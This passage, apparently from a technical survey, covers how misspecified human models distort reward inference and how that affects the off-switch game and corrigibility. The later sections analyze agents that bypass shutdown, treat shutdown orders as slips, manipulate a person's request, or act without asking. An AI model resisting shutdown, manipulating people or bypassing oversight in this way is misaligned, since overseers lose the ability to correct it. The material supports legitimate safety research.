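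The adversary in a robust MDP can also be a poor model of a person. In a zero-sum game the opponent is trying to make the agent lose, and planning for the worst gives a minimax guarantee, which is a minimum score that holds against any opponent. In an assistance game the person wants the agent to succeed. They repeat themselves, correct its mistakes and work around its habits, but a policy designed for the least favorable person in the set may never give them the chance to do so.

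## Proofs and tests on inferring a person's goal with the wrong model

A person's corrections help only if the agent interprets them properly, and it interprets them using the same human model that may be wrong. Bounds on planning error mostly don't cover errors in this interpretation. Researchers have separately studied how far an error in the human model can distort the goal an agent infers, and which errors are safer to make.

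### From behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out a reward function from behavior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard Bayesian version, which is the belief update from assistance games applied to a whole record of behavior. For a prior p(r) over reward functions r and a set D of observed states and actions, it gives

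p(r | D) ∝ p(r) · Π [ exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)) ]

where the product runs over the observations and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, if r is the reward. The fraction is the Boltzmann formula. Maximum likelihood is a cheaper method that ignores the prior and picks the single reward that makes the observed behavior most probable. Bajgar and colleagues warn against relying on one answer, because several rewards can explain the same behavior equally well, even with unlimited data.

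Suppose a cyclist can take a fast road or a quiet one and takes the quiet one 73% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 1 infers that the quiet road is worth 1 point more to her, while an agent that assumes β = 3 infers a difference of a third of a point. Both conclude that she prefers the quiet road. But if she takes it because she wrongly believes that the fast road is usually closed, she may actually prefer the fast road, and watching her for longer will only make both agents more confident in their conclusion.

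### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about maximum likelihood that seem to conflict. They measure the error in the human model by KL divergence, which is the average, over the person's real actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its modeled probability. If a driver brakes 90% of the time and the modeled probability is 95%, the divergence is 0.021. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred ones θ̃.

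Their negative theorem covers any problem with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half its maximum possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 1 like high numbers, and people with θ near 0 like low ones. This person's θ is near 0, but they greatly overrate a tiny range of numbers right next to 1, where the probability density is about a billion times what the model predicts. The range is so narrow that they hardly ever pick from it, which keeps the KL divergence small. But if the agent sees a single choice, the number 1, it wrongly infers that θ is near 1, because maximum likelihood uses only the density at the observed point.

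The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one. When actions are continuous, this requirement does little to exclude unusual data, because the most likely point can lie in a range that the person almost never chooses. Hong and colleagues concede that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice, but it rules out any guarantee based only on a small KL divergence.

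The positive theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Fix an action and plot the logarithm of its probability against θ. The curve must bend downward everywhere, by at least some fixed amount c, so it has only one peak. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. If this holds for both the real person and the model, then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL

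where E averages over the data the person might produce, and KL is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits.

Suppose the data is unlimited, and let d be the distance between θ̃ and θ*. Since the model fits best at θ̃, moving from there to θ* lowers the average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)d². No setting of the model can fit the person's behavior better than the person's own policy does, and at θ* the model's average log-likelihood is below that policy's by exactly the KL divergence. The drop from θ̃ to θ* is therefore at most the KL divergence, and so is (c/2)d².

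If c is 0.5, a divergence of 0.021 allows an error of up to 0.29 in θ. If c is 0.005, the same divergence allows an error of up to 2.9. A small c means that behavior hardly depends on θ, so the data carry little information about θ.

Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Someone may take the stairs when they have plenty of time, the elevator when they are in a mild hurry, and the stairs again when they are too rushed to wait. The probability of taking the stairs then has two peaks, and an agent with a slightly wrong model can settle on the wrong one. Hong and colleagues give an example on a grid of nine squares, where moving up is the best action if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

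They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the transition probabilities someone believes in differ from the true ones by a total of ΔP, the divergence is at most 2|A|Rmax·ΔP/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ΔP = 0.05, the bound is 50, which is too large to guarantee anything. The same factor of (1 − γ)² also weakens the simulation lemma.

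Their experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In a small grid world, simulated people chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearby stop worth 1, with lava along the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each move. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In the video game Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated players misjudged the thrust or were still learning. In both settings, the agent assumed near-optimal play and tried to infer the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Its error grew at most linearly with the divergence.

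Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players did not compensate enough for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. As the agent's human model moved in steps from near-optimal play to the imitation, the agent's estimate of the pad's position gradually became more accurate. This is weaker support than it looks, because each step mixed in more of the correct human model, which a designer cannot do, and the agent had only one number to infer.

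### Which errors inference tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in the model of the person leave the inferred reward usable when the agent has unlimited data. One standard for usable is that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter standard is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

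A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error under either standard. The Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. People in Kwon and colleagues' cup-stacking task don't meet this condition, because most of them built the tower with the lower average score. The Boltzmann model also gets the full ranking right only if it is correct about everything except possibly β.

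A wrong β is tolerable because it only rescales the reward, as in the cyclist's case. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how far a person whose β differs from the agent's assumption falls short of what the agent regards as good behavior. The bound grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% mismatch as for a 10% one.

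The standard models are not robust to errors in the discount factor or the transition rule. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically. An arbitrarily small error in either the discount factor or the transition rule can lead to a distance of 0.5, which means the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

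For example, suppose an agent assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 and considers a reward function that gives 900 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. Under that assumption the two cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function explains the behavior of someone who doesn't care about the room just as well as a reward function that ignores the room does. If γ is really 0.91, the total is −10, and an agent pursuing this reward would avoid the room. If γ is 0.89, the total is +10, and the agent would seek the room out. Rewards and penalties that cancel on average under the assumed transition probabilities cause the same problem when those probabilities are wrong.

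Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behavior can reverse the inferred preference under any model whose predictions vary continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who likes tea better than coffee by 0.01 points picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one person for the other. This is a complete reversal on their scale, although the tea drinker who gets coffee loses only 0.01 points.

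These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues' proof that the reward error shrinks along with the error in γ, but the assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single θ, and their experiments infer a single number. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a single reward, and that distance between parameters can mislead, because a very small reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behavior. They also allow every possible reward function, including the strange one about the room, which few designers would consider.

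A shorter list of candidate rewards makes the inference more stable, and Skalse and Abate agree that it might avoid some of their negative results. But the true reward has to be on the list, and a shorter list is less likely to include it.

Some errors shrink with more data. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an observer who watches someone learn which of four options gives the highest reward, but who is wrong about the learner's initial beliefs. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds, as the learner's experience outweighed those beliefs. However, the observer knew the learner's exact choice probabilities, which someone watching a real person would not know.

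### People who teach and people who don't

So far the person has pursued a goal while the agent watched. Someone who knows that a robot is trying to learn from them may act differently. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person showing a robot where it may walk. The robot knows that pavement is always allowed but doesn't know whether grass is. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show the robot that it can.

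Suppose a robot starts with even odds that crossing the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability to one third. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed. The pragmatic robot's conclusion is much too strong if the person was not teaching, and the literal robot's is too weak if they were.

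Milli and Dragan prove that one of these mismatches is never worse than the other. Call the literal human H₀ and the pedagogic human H₁. The literal robot R₀ is the best response to H₀, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. U(H, R) is the payoff that the two players share. The proof takes three lines:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because a pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does.
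- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

A literal robot paired with a person who teaches therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot paired with a person who doesn't. This holds in any game with a shared payoff, even if the person is irrational in many ways, as long as teaching doesn't make the outcome worse. The result doesn't settle which robot to build, because a designer can't choose the person, and the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one with people who teach as modeled.

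To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan used data that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents per point. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that someone else would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that the demonstrator would also earn that person's points. This second group visited more of the safe colors and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times.

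Milli and Dragan gave the recordings to both robots and counted how often each one's best guess was the true reward function. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with the people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

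Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the participants in the teaching group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so the participants must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways that nobody has identified, and these hurt the pragmatic robot more.

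### Better predictions, worse inferences

A more accurate human model does not necessarily improve reward inference. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which people mix literal and pedagogic behavior from step to step. It predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model, but the robot that used it inferred the reward no more accurately than before.

They also prove that a model can predict behavior better and still be a worse guide to goals. Their numbers fit a robot that watches someone make a drink on nine mornings. On three mornings the person wants tea and reaches for the teapot twice and a cup once. On the other six they want coffee and reach for a cup twice and the coffee tin four times. Two models agree that a tea drinker reaches for the teapot two thirds of the time and a cup one third. They disagree about coffee:

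| | Cup, if coffee | Tin, if coffee | Probability of the nine actions, given the goals | Probability of the nine goals, given the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | four times that of model 2 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | a quarter that of model 1 | 4/27 = 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the real frequencies exactly. But when the person reaches for a cup, a robot using model 1 can't tell what the person wants, while a robot using model 2 considers coffee more likely, which was right two times out of three.

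The example depends on a second error. The robot assumes that tea and coffee are equally common, but the person wanted coffee twice as often. Model 2's mistake about cups happens to offset this error. If the robot knew how common each drink was, model 1, the better predictor, would also be better for inferring the person's goal, scoring 0.148 to model 2's 0.128. So this proof is not an argument against accurate models in general.

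Even with a correct prior, an imperfect model can predict people's actions well and still infer their goals badly. For example, it can gain a lot of predictive accuracy by learning how people hold a cup, which reveals nothing about the drink they want, while getting the informative actions slightly wrong. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) studies a related question about training by comparing how well human models score on measures of behavior with how well robot policies perform after training against them. It concludes that a model's behavioral quality is not the same as its usefulness for training.

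### The case for the pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fisac reach a different conclusion from Milli and Dragan. In their block-building game, a literal robot could finish shape B for someone who wanted shape A. A block at the side, which both shapes need, at most doubles the robot's odds on A. If the robot's prior probability of A was b, its new probability is at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below 1/3, this is less than one half, so the person can't correct the robot.

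The doubling comes from the number of first moves that are ideal for each goal. If k first moves are ideal for the true goal and m are ideal for the rival goal, a move that is ideal for both multiplies the odds on the true goal by at most m/k. When every ideal move for one goal is also ideal for the other, a person pursuing the first goal has no move that would show which goal they have.

A pragmatic robot avoids the ceiling by modeling how a person would act to influence a literal robot. Someone who wants B does best to place the top block, because only B needs it and even a literal robot will then be certain of the goal. Someone who wants A must place a side block. The pragmatic robot therefore takes a side block to mean A, even if it was nearly sure of B at the start. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for games of this kind, the resulting pair of policies is optimal and the person loses nothing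 by signaling.

The proof assumes a person who is perfectly rational about small advantages. Suppose a pragmatic robot starts with a 20% probability on A. By the paper's formulas, seeing a side block raises that probability to 53% if the robot assumes β = 3 for the person, just enough for it to build A instead of B. If it assumes β = 1, the probability rises to only 31% and the robot still builds B.

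Lazarski and Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan's concern about robustness. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, however accurate its human model is, and that this gives the person more control over the outcome. The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, compares the two arguments. Suppose 20% of people want A and 80% want B, and the robots know this. Anyone who wants A starts with the side. A literal human who wants B starts with the side or the top equally often, and a pedagogic human who wants B always starts with the top. The robots respond as in the limit of perfect rationality.

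| Robot and human | Success if the person wants A | Success if the person wants B | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Literal robot, either human | 0% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 100% | 50% | 0.6 |

The last column follows Milli and Dragan's ranking, and a designer who saw only that column would choose the literal robot for people who don't teach. That robot gets its 0.8 by ignoring every signal and building what most people want, so it never serves anyone who wants A. With literal humans, the pragmatic robot always builds A for those who want it but fails half of those who want B.

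The pragmatic robot has the higher average success rate if more than half of the people teach. With the 70% share from one of Milli and Dragan's groups, it would succeed 88% of the time. With the share from their other group, where the pedagogic model better described only about 10% of the participants, it would succeed 64% of the time. These shares come from a different task, and their participants also departed from the pedagogic model in ways this calculation leaves out.

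An average may also be the wrong standard. Someone who wants A and could have placed both blocks alone is worse off with the literal robot than with no robot. Someone who wants B can avoid the pragmatic robot's mistake by starting with the top block, and might learn to after a few failures. No such workaround exists for the literal robot within its single move. A workaround here means steering the robot through ordinary moves in the task, which is separate from shutting it down. Lazarski and Fisac leave open whether people would learn to start with the top block, since they computed all their results and tested no human participants.

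### Agents that notice a bad fit

Both robots act on their model's best guess, even if the model explains the person badly. A more cautious robot would estimate how well its model fits and rely on it less when the fit is poor. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by reinterpreting β. A low β in the Boltzmann formula normally means that the person is erratic, but here it is treated as a sign that the robot's model does not explain the person's behavior, whatever the reason.

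The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule at every step. Suppose it considers only β = 3 and β = 0, and starts with them equally likely. Suppose also that one of two directions is better by 1 point for someone heading to the goal the robot assumes. Under β = 3 a person takes the worse direction 5% of the time, and under β = 0 half the time. After one step in the worse direction, the probability of β = 3 falls from 50% to 9%, and after two it is below 1%. Old observations gradually lose weight, so a high β can become probable again.

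Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person was walking. In one scenario, the person steps around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about. A robot with a fixed high β keeps predicting that the person will walk straight to the goal, and it may fly too close. A robot that updates β spreads its predictions over more of the room and keeps a wider distance. The planner accepts only paths with at most a 1% predicted chance of collision. That figure still depends on the model, but the model's predictions are now less certain when its earlier ones have been poor. A quadcopter can also safely keep its distance by default, whereas a robot holding a door or a hot pan may have no safe way to back off.

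*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to learning what someone wants. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot's model includes distance from the table but not distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm a little, so an ordinary learning robot infers that the person wants the cup nearer the table. Tracking uncertainty among its hypotheses doesn't help when none of them is right.

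The robot can detect the problem by asking whether the push was an efficient way to get the effect it noticed. Let u be the person's push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate of β is

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. If a push of strength 2 would have been enough and the person used 2.1, β̂ is about 8.5. If they used 5, mostly sideways, it is about 0.17. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction concerned something it knows about, and scales its learning accordingly. If that probability is near zero, it learns almost nothing from the push.

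To calibrate the method, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, and then varied which of these features the robot's model included. The method's estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting, and close to zero otherwise. In another study, where people corrected the arm in person, the method reduced unintended learning.

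*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations and acknowledges that learning less still doesn't give the robot the correct behavior. The person who wanted more room still has a cup too close to them. The robot may also ignore a relevant correction from a clumsy person, because an inefficient push looks the same whatever caused it. In the terms used here, the method tends to turn harmful failures into benign ones. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) infers β together with the person's goal and lets both change over time, as they would for a shopper wandering through a grocery store.

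All these methods work only when the person's behavior visibly departs from the model. Someone who turns the thermostat up to 30 degrees to warm the room faster acts just like someone who loves heat. The model fits this behavior perfectly, so the robot confidently infers the wrong goal. The block-building robot can't detect its error either, because it expects every move that a literal or pedagogic human makes.

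*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method that learns people's beliefs about how the world works, including false ones, and uses them to infer people's goals. It learns the beliefs by observing people on tasks with known goals, where any odd behavior must come from those beliefs. In simulation, the method recovered accurate rewards, while an agent that assumed correct beliefs learned wrong rewards. In a study of 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the learned beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. Reddy and colleagues then used the beliefs to assist the players, by working out where each player expected a move to take the spacecraft and choosing the move that would really take it there.

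This method depends on the known goals. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an agent can't learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same behavior just by looking for the simplest joint explanation. The agent needs information from another source. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 paper on recovering misaligned rewards, the robot gets it by asking the person for targeted explanations.

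## When the agent defers, overrides or withholds information

A robot that asks people for explanations can still misunderstand them, so people also need to be able to stop it. An agent that plans ahead may have a reason to prevent this, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Whether it lets people stop it depends partly on how well they make decisions according to its human model.

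### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot and the person receive the same payoff.

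A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

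This argument requires the person's decision to depend on U. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting would yield U some of the time and 0 the rest, which is never better than the better of the other two options.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting for a rational person is worth 6. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability p, waiting is worth

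0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

so the robot should wait only if p is below 0.4. The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, it should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

The robot has to estimate p, and the two ways of getting it wrong have different costs:

| Error rate the robot assumes | Person's real error rate | Robot's choice | True value | Value of the better choice |
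|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Waits | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0% | Acts | 2 | 6 |

Overrating the person is the smaller mistake here, losing 1 point where underrating them loses 4, but the comparison reverses if the robot has good reason to be confident in its action. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10p, where p is the person's error rate. Deferring to someone who errs half the time then loses 4 points, and overriding a perfect judge loses 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

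In all these failures, the person still does better than the 0 they would get with no robot. A wrong belief about the action itself can do more damage. Suppose the robot thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, when the real probability is 0.3, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7, so it acts. Acting is actually worth −4, while waiting would have been worth 1.

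### Which mistakes matter

People may make one kind of mistake more often than another. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) allow for any pattern of mistakes and any belief about U. They show that the robot needs only five numbers to decide whether to wait: the probability that the action is good, the average value of good actions, the average value of bad ones, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. Waiting beats acting if the losses the person prevents by stopping bad actions outweigh the gains they forgo by stopping good ones.

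In the first example, someone who stops every bad action and half of the good ones decides wrongly 30% of the time, but waiting for them is worth 3, compared with 2 for acting immediately or waiting for someone who approves everything. High stakes favor waiting. If the action yields 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 otherwise, a robot acting alone would be wrong only 10% of the time, but it should still defer to a person who errs up to 36% of the time.

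Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes most of their mistakes when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's belief about U is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

where the slope is how quickly the person's chance of approving the action rises with U, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The second term is what corrections would cost if they were random. For μ = 1 and a person with β = 1, waiting costs the robot about 0.12 if σ is 1, but gains about 0.21 if σ is 2.

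Adding uncertainty makes a robot more likely to wait, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues it also made the robot less useful. The robot was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of another source among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a person whose interventions are informative.

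### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even the best possible agent sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational person.

In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

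| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. If the agent could tell the user which code it had, the user would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2.

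Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if it can communicate everything it observes, or if the person already knows everything the agent knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can make the optimal agent defer less. A designer who sees an agent bypass its user therefore can't conclude from this alone that the agent's model of the user is wrong.

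### Errors that remove the incentive to obey

The off-switch theorem assumes that the true reward function is among those the agent considers possible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. The agent in this example still doesn't know what the person wants, learns from their orders, and assumes that they almost always give the best order.

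The agent can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan. The risky plan is worth 2 if the person's reward parameter θ is 0, but −50 if θ is 1, and the two are equally likely. In 10% of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error, so it values the risky plan at +54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. Suppose θ is 1 and the agent has the error:

1. The person orders the safe plan. The agent values the risky plan at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and both are more than 1. It starts the risky plan whatever it infers from the order.
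2. The person orders a shutdown partway through. The agent values stopping at 0 and continuing at 2 or more, so it continues. According to its model, nobody would want to stop here, so it treats the order as a slip and learns nothing from it.
3. The agent finishes the plan, and the person loses 50.

This happens 5% of the time and lowers the person's average outcome by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 1.45 in total, so the person would be better off without the agent, whatever orders they give.

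Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey shutdown orders, so the person can order the safe plan and order a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one. The person receives 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can bypass the point where the person can stop it, it does, and the person's expected value is negative again. This failure is adversarial because giving the agent one more option raises the value it expects while lowering the value the person receives.

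Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the reward is large, even an agent that is working properly shuts down and accomplishes nothing. Utility indifference instead sets the reward equal to what the agent would have received by continuing. In Carey's version, the agent accepts the shutdown button if avoiding it has any disadvantage, but avoids it for the slightest gain, such as being able to reuse the button's parts.

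Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same trouble. In a simple case from the off-switch game, a robot that is certain its action is good will defer only to a person who never stops a good action. If the person occasionally stops good actions, the robot acts without deferring, even if its action is in fact disastrous.

Carey's game shows that uncertainty about a person's goals does not guarantee that an agent will accept shutdown. Like Doyle's counterexample, it can't show how common the problem is, because Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50. Similarly, the off-switch theorem proves that an agent can have a reason to accept correction without special code for it, but not that agents trained in practice will have that reason.

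### Orders the robot cannot explain

Leaving a feature out of the reward is a more common error than reversing a sign. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a person, some of them bad. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then acts on that estimate. The paper compares it with a robot that follows every order and calls the difference in reward the autonomy advantage.

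A robot that acts optimally on a correct model of a person never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the person is imperfect. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. When the person is less rational, the robot can eventually improve more on obedience, but it takes longer to learn from their orders.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots whose list of features was wrong. Robots whose list included irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct list, and they still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose list left out features obeyed less often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.

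A person may prefer a slower, more expensive train because it has a quiet carriage, and tell a booking assistant to buy a ticket for it. If the assistant's model includes only speed and price, no positive weights on those features would make this train the best choice. The assistant concludes that the person made a mistake and books the faster, cheaper train. With more features in its model, the assistant can find a reason for more of the orders it receives.

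A robot can test its model by checking for orders the model can't explain. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that estimates the reward by maximum likelihood, with a suitable limit on the estimate's size, follows a person's first order whenever some possible reward would make that order the best one. Their robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

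A wrong β only rescales the reward that the maximum-likelihood robot infers, so it doesn't change what that robot does. It can change what the robot that is optimal under the model does, because β determines how much weight that robot gives to orders compared with its prior.

Carey replies that the test misses errors in how the robot represents actions. Suppose the robot records a good action and a bad one under the same name. When the person orders the good one, the robot predicts the order perfectly and passes the test. After the trial period, it may carry out the bad action every time. In that case, if the good action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

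### Shutdown under weaker assumptions

Carey proposed that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on an entire prior and reward function. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out what else a person needs to be safe. They require three things:

- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
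- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected value of at least 0, so the agent can't avoid it by making itself indispensable.

Such an agent provably benefits the person. Whenever continuing is worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent is therefore worth at least as much as one that always shuts down, which is worth at least 0 because of caution.

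A vigilant person doesn't need to be rational in general and may stop the agent too often. If 60% of the agent's actions are good, someone who stops every bad action and half of the good ones is vigilant, even though they make the wrong decision 30% of the time. Someone who approves every good action and half of the bad ones is wrong only 20% of the time but isn't vigilant.

Carey and Everitt also show how an assistance-game agent can do harm by relying on details of its human model. A person wants one of three things and tells the agent which. The agent can manipulate the person first, which distorts the request, and then infer what they originally wanted. Two models differ on how the manipulation changes the request. An honest, obedient agent scores 2/3 under both models. The manipulative agent scores slightly more if it decodes the request with the right model, but −2/3 with the wrong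 one, which is worse than shutting down.

These conditions are hard to verify because vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who knew that utility could build an agent to maximize it directly.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that waits for approval in the off-switch game, however often the person makes mistakes. The agent has five utilities in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in the task can justify skipping approval.

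Waiting for a person isn't enough to make the agent beneficial. In the first example, waiting for someone who errs 70% of the time is worth 6 − 7 = −1. Nayebi proves that an agent can be fully correctable and still do harm, and relies on vigilance and caution to rule this out.

Nayebi's guarantee allows for small errors in the learned utilities. In the one-step game, the chance of a violation is at most the total error times a constant that depends on the safety margins between the weights. If all three margins are 1, and the learned utility's error and the planner's shortfall from the best score are each at most 0.002, the chance of a violation is at most 3%. A reversed sign in the first utility would be a far larger error, and the bound would then no longer limit the chance of a violation.

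The version with many steps needs much stronger conditions, because future rewards could outweigh the immediate loss from a violation. Nayebi requires every margin to be larger than the biggest change future rewards could make to the score. By the paper's definitions, the smallest margin is at most α₄, the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, and the biggest change exceeds 9α₄γ/(1 − γ). The requirement can be met only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead.

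Other recent proposals relax different assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for making an agent with any goal accept shutdown, whereas the off-switch theorem needs an agent that already tries to serve the person. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an agent to respect shutdown requests only in specified circumstances, which could exclude a request from the toddler in the car.

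### Three reasons to withhold information

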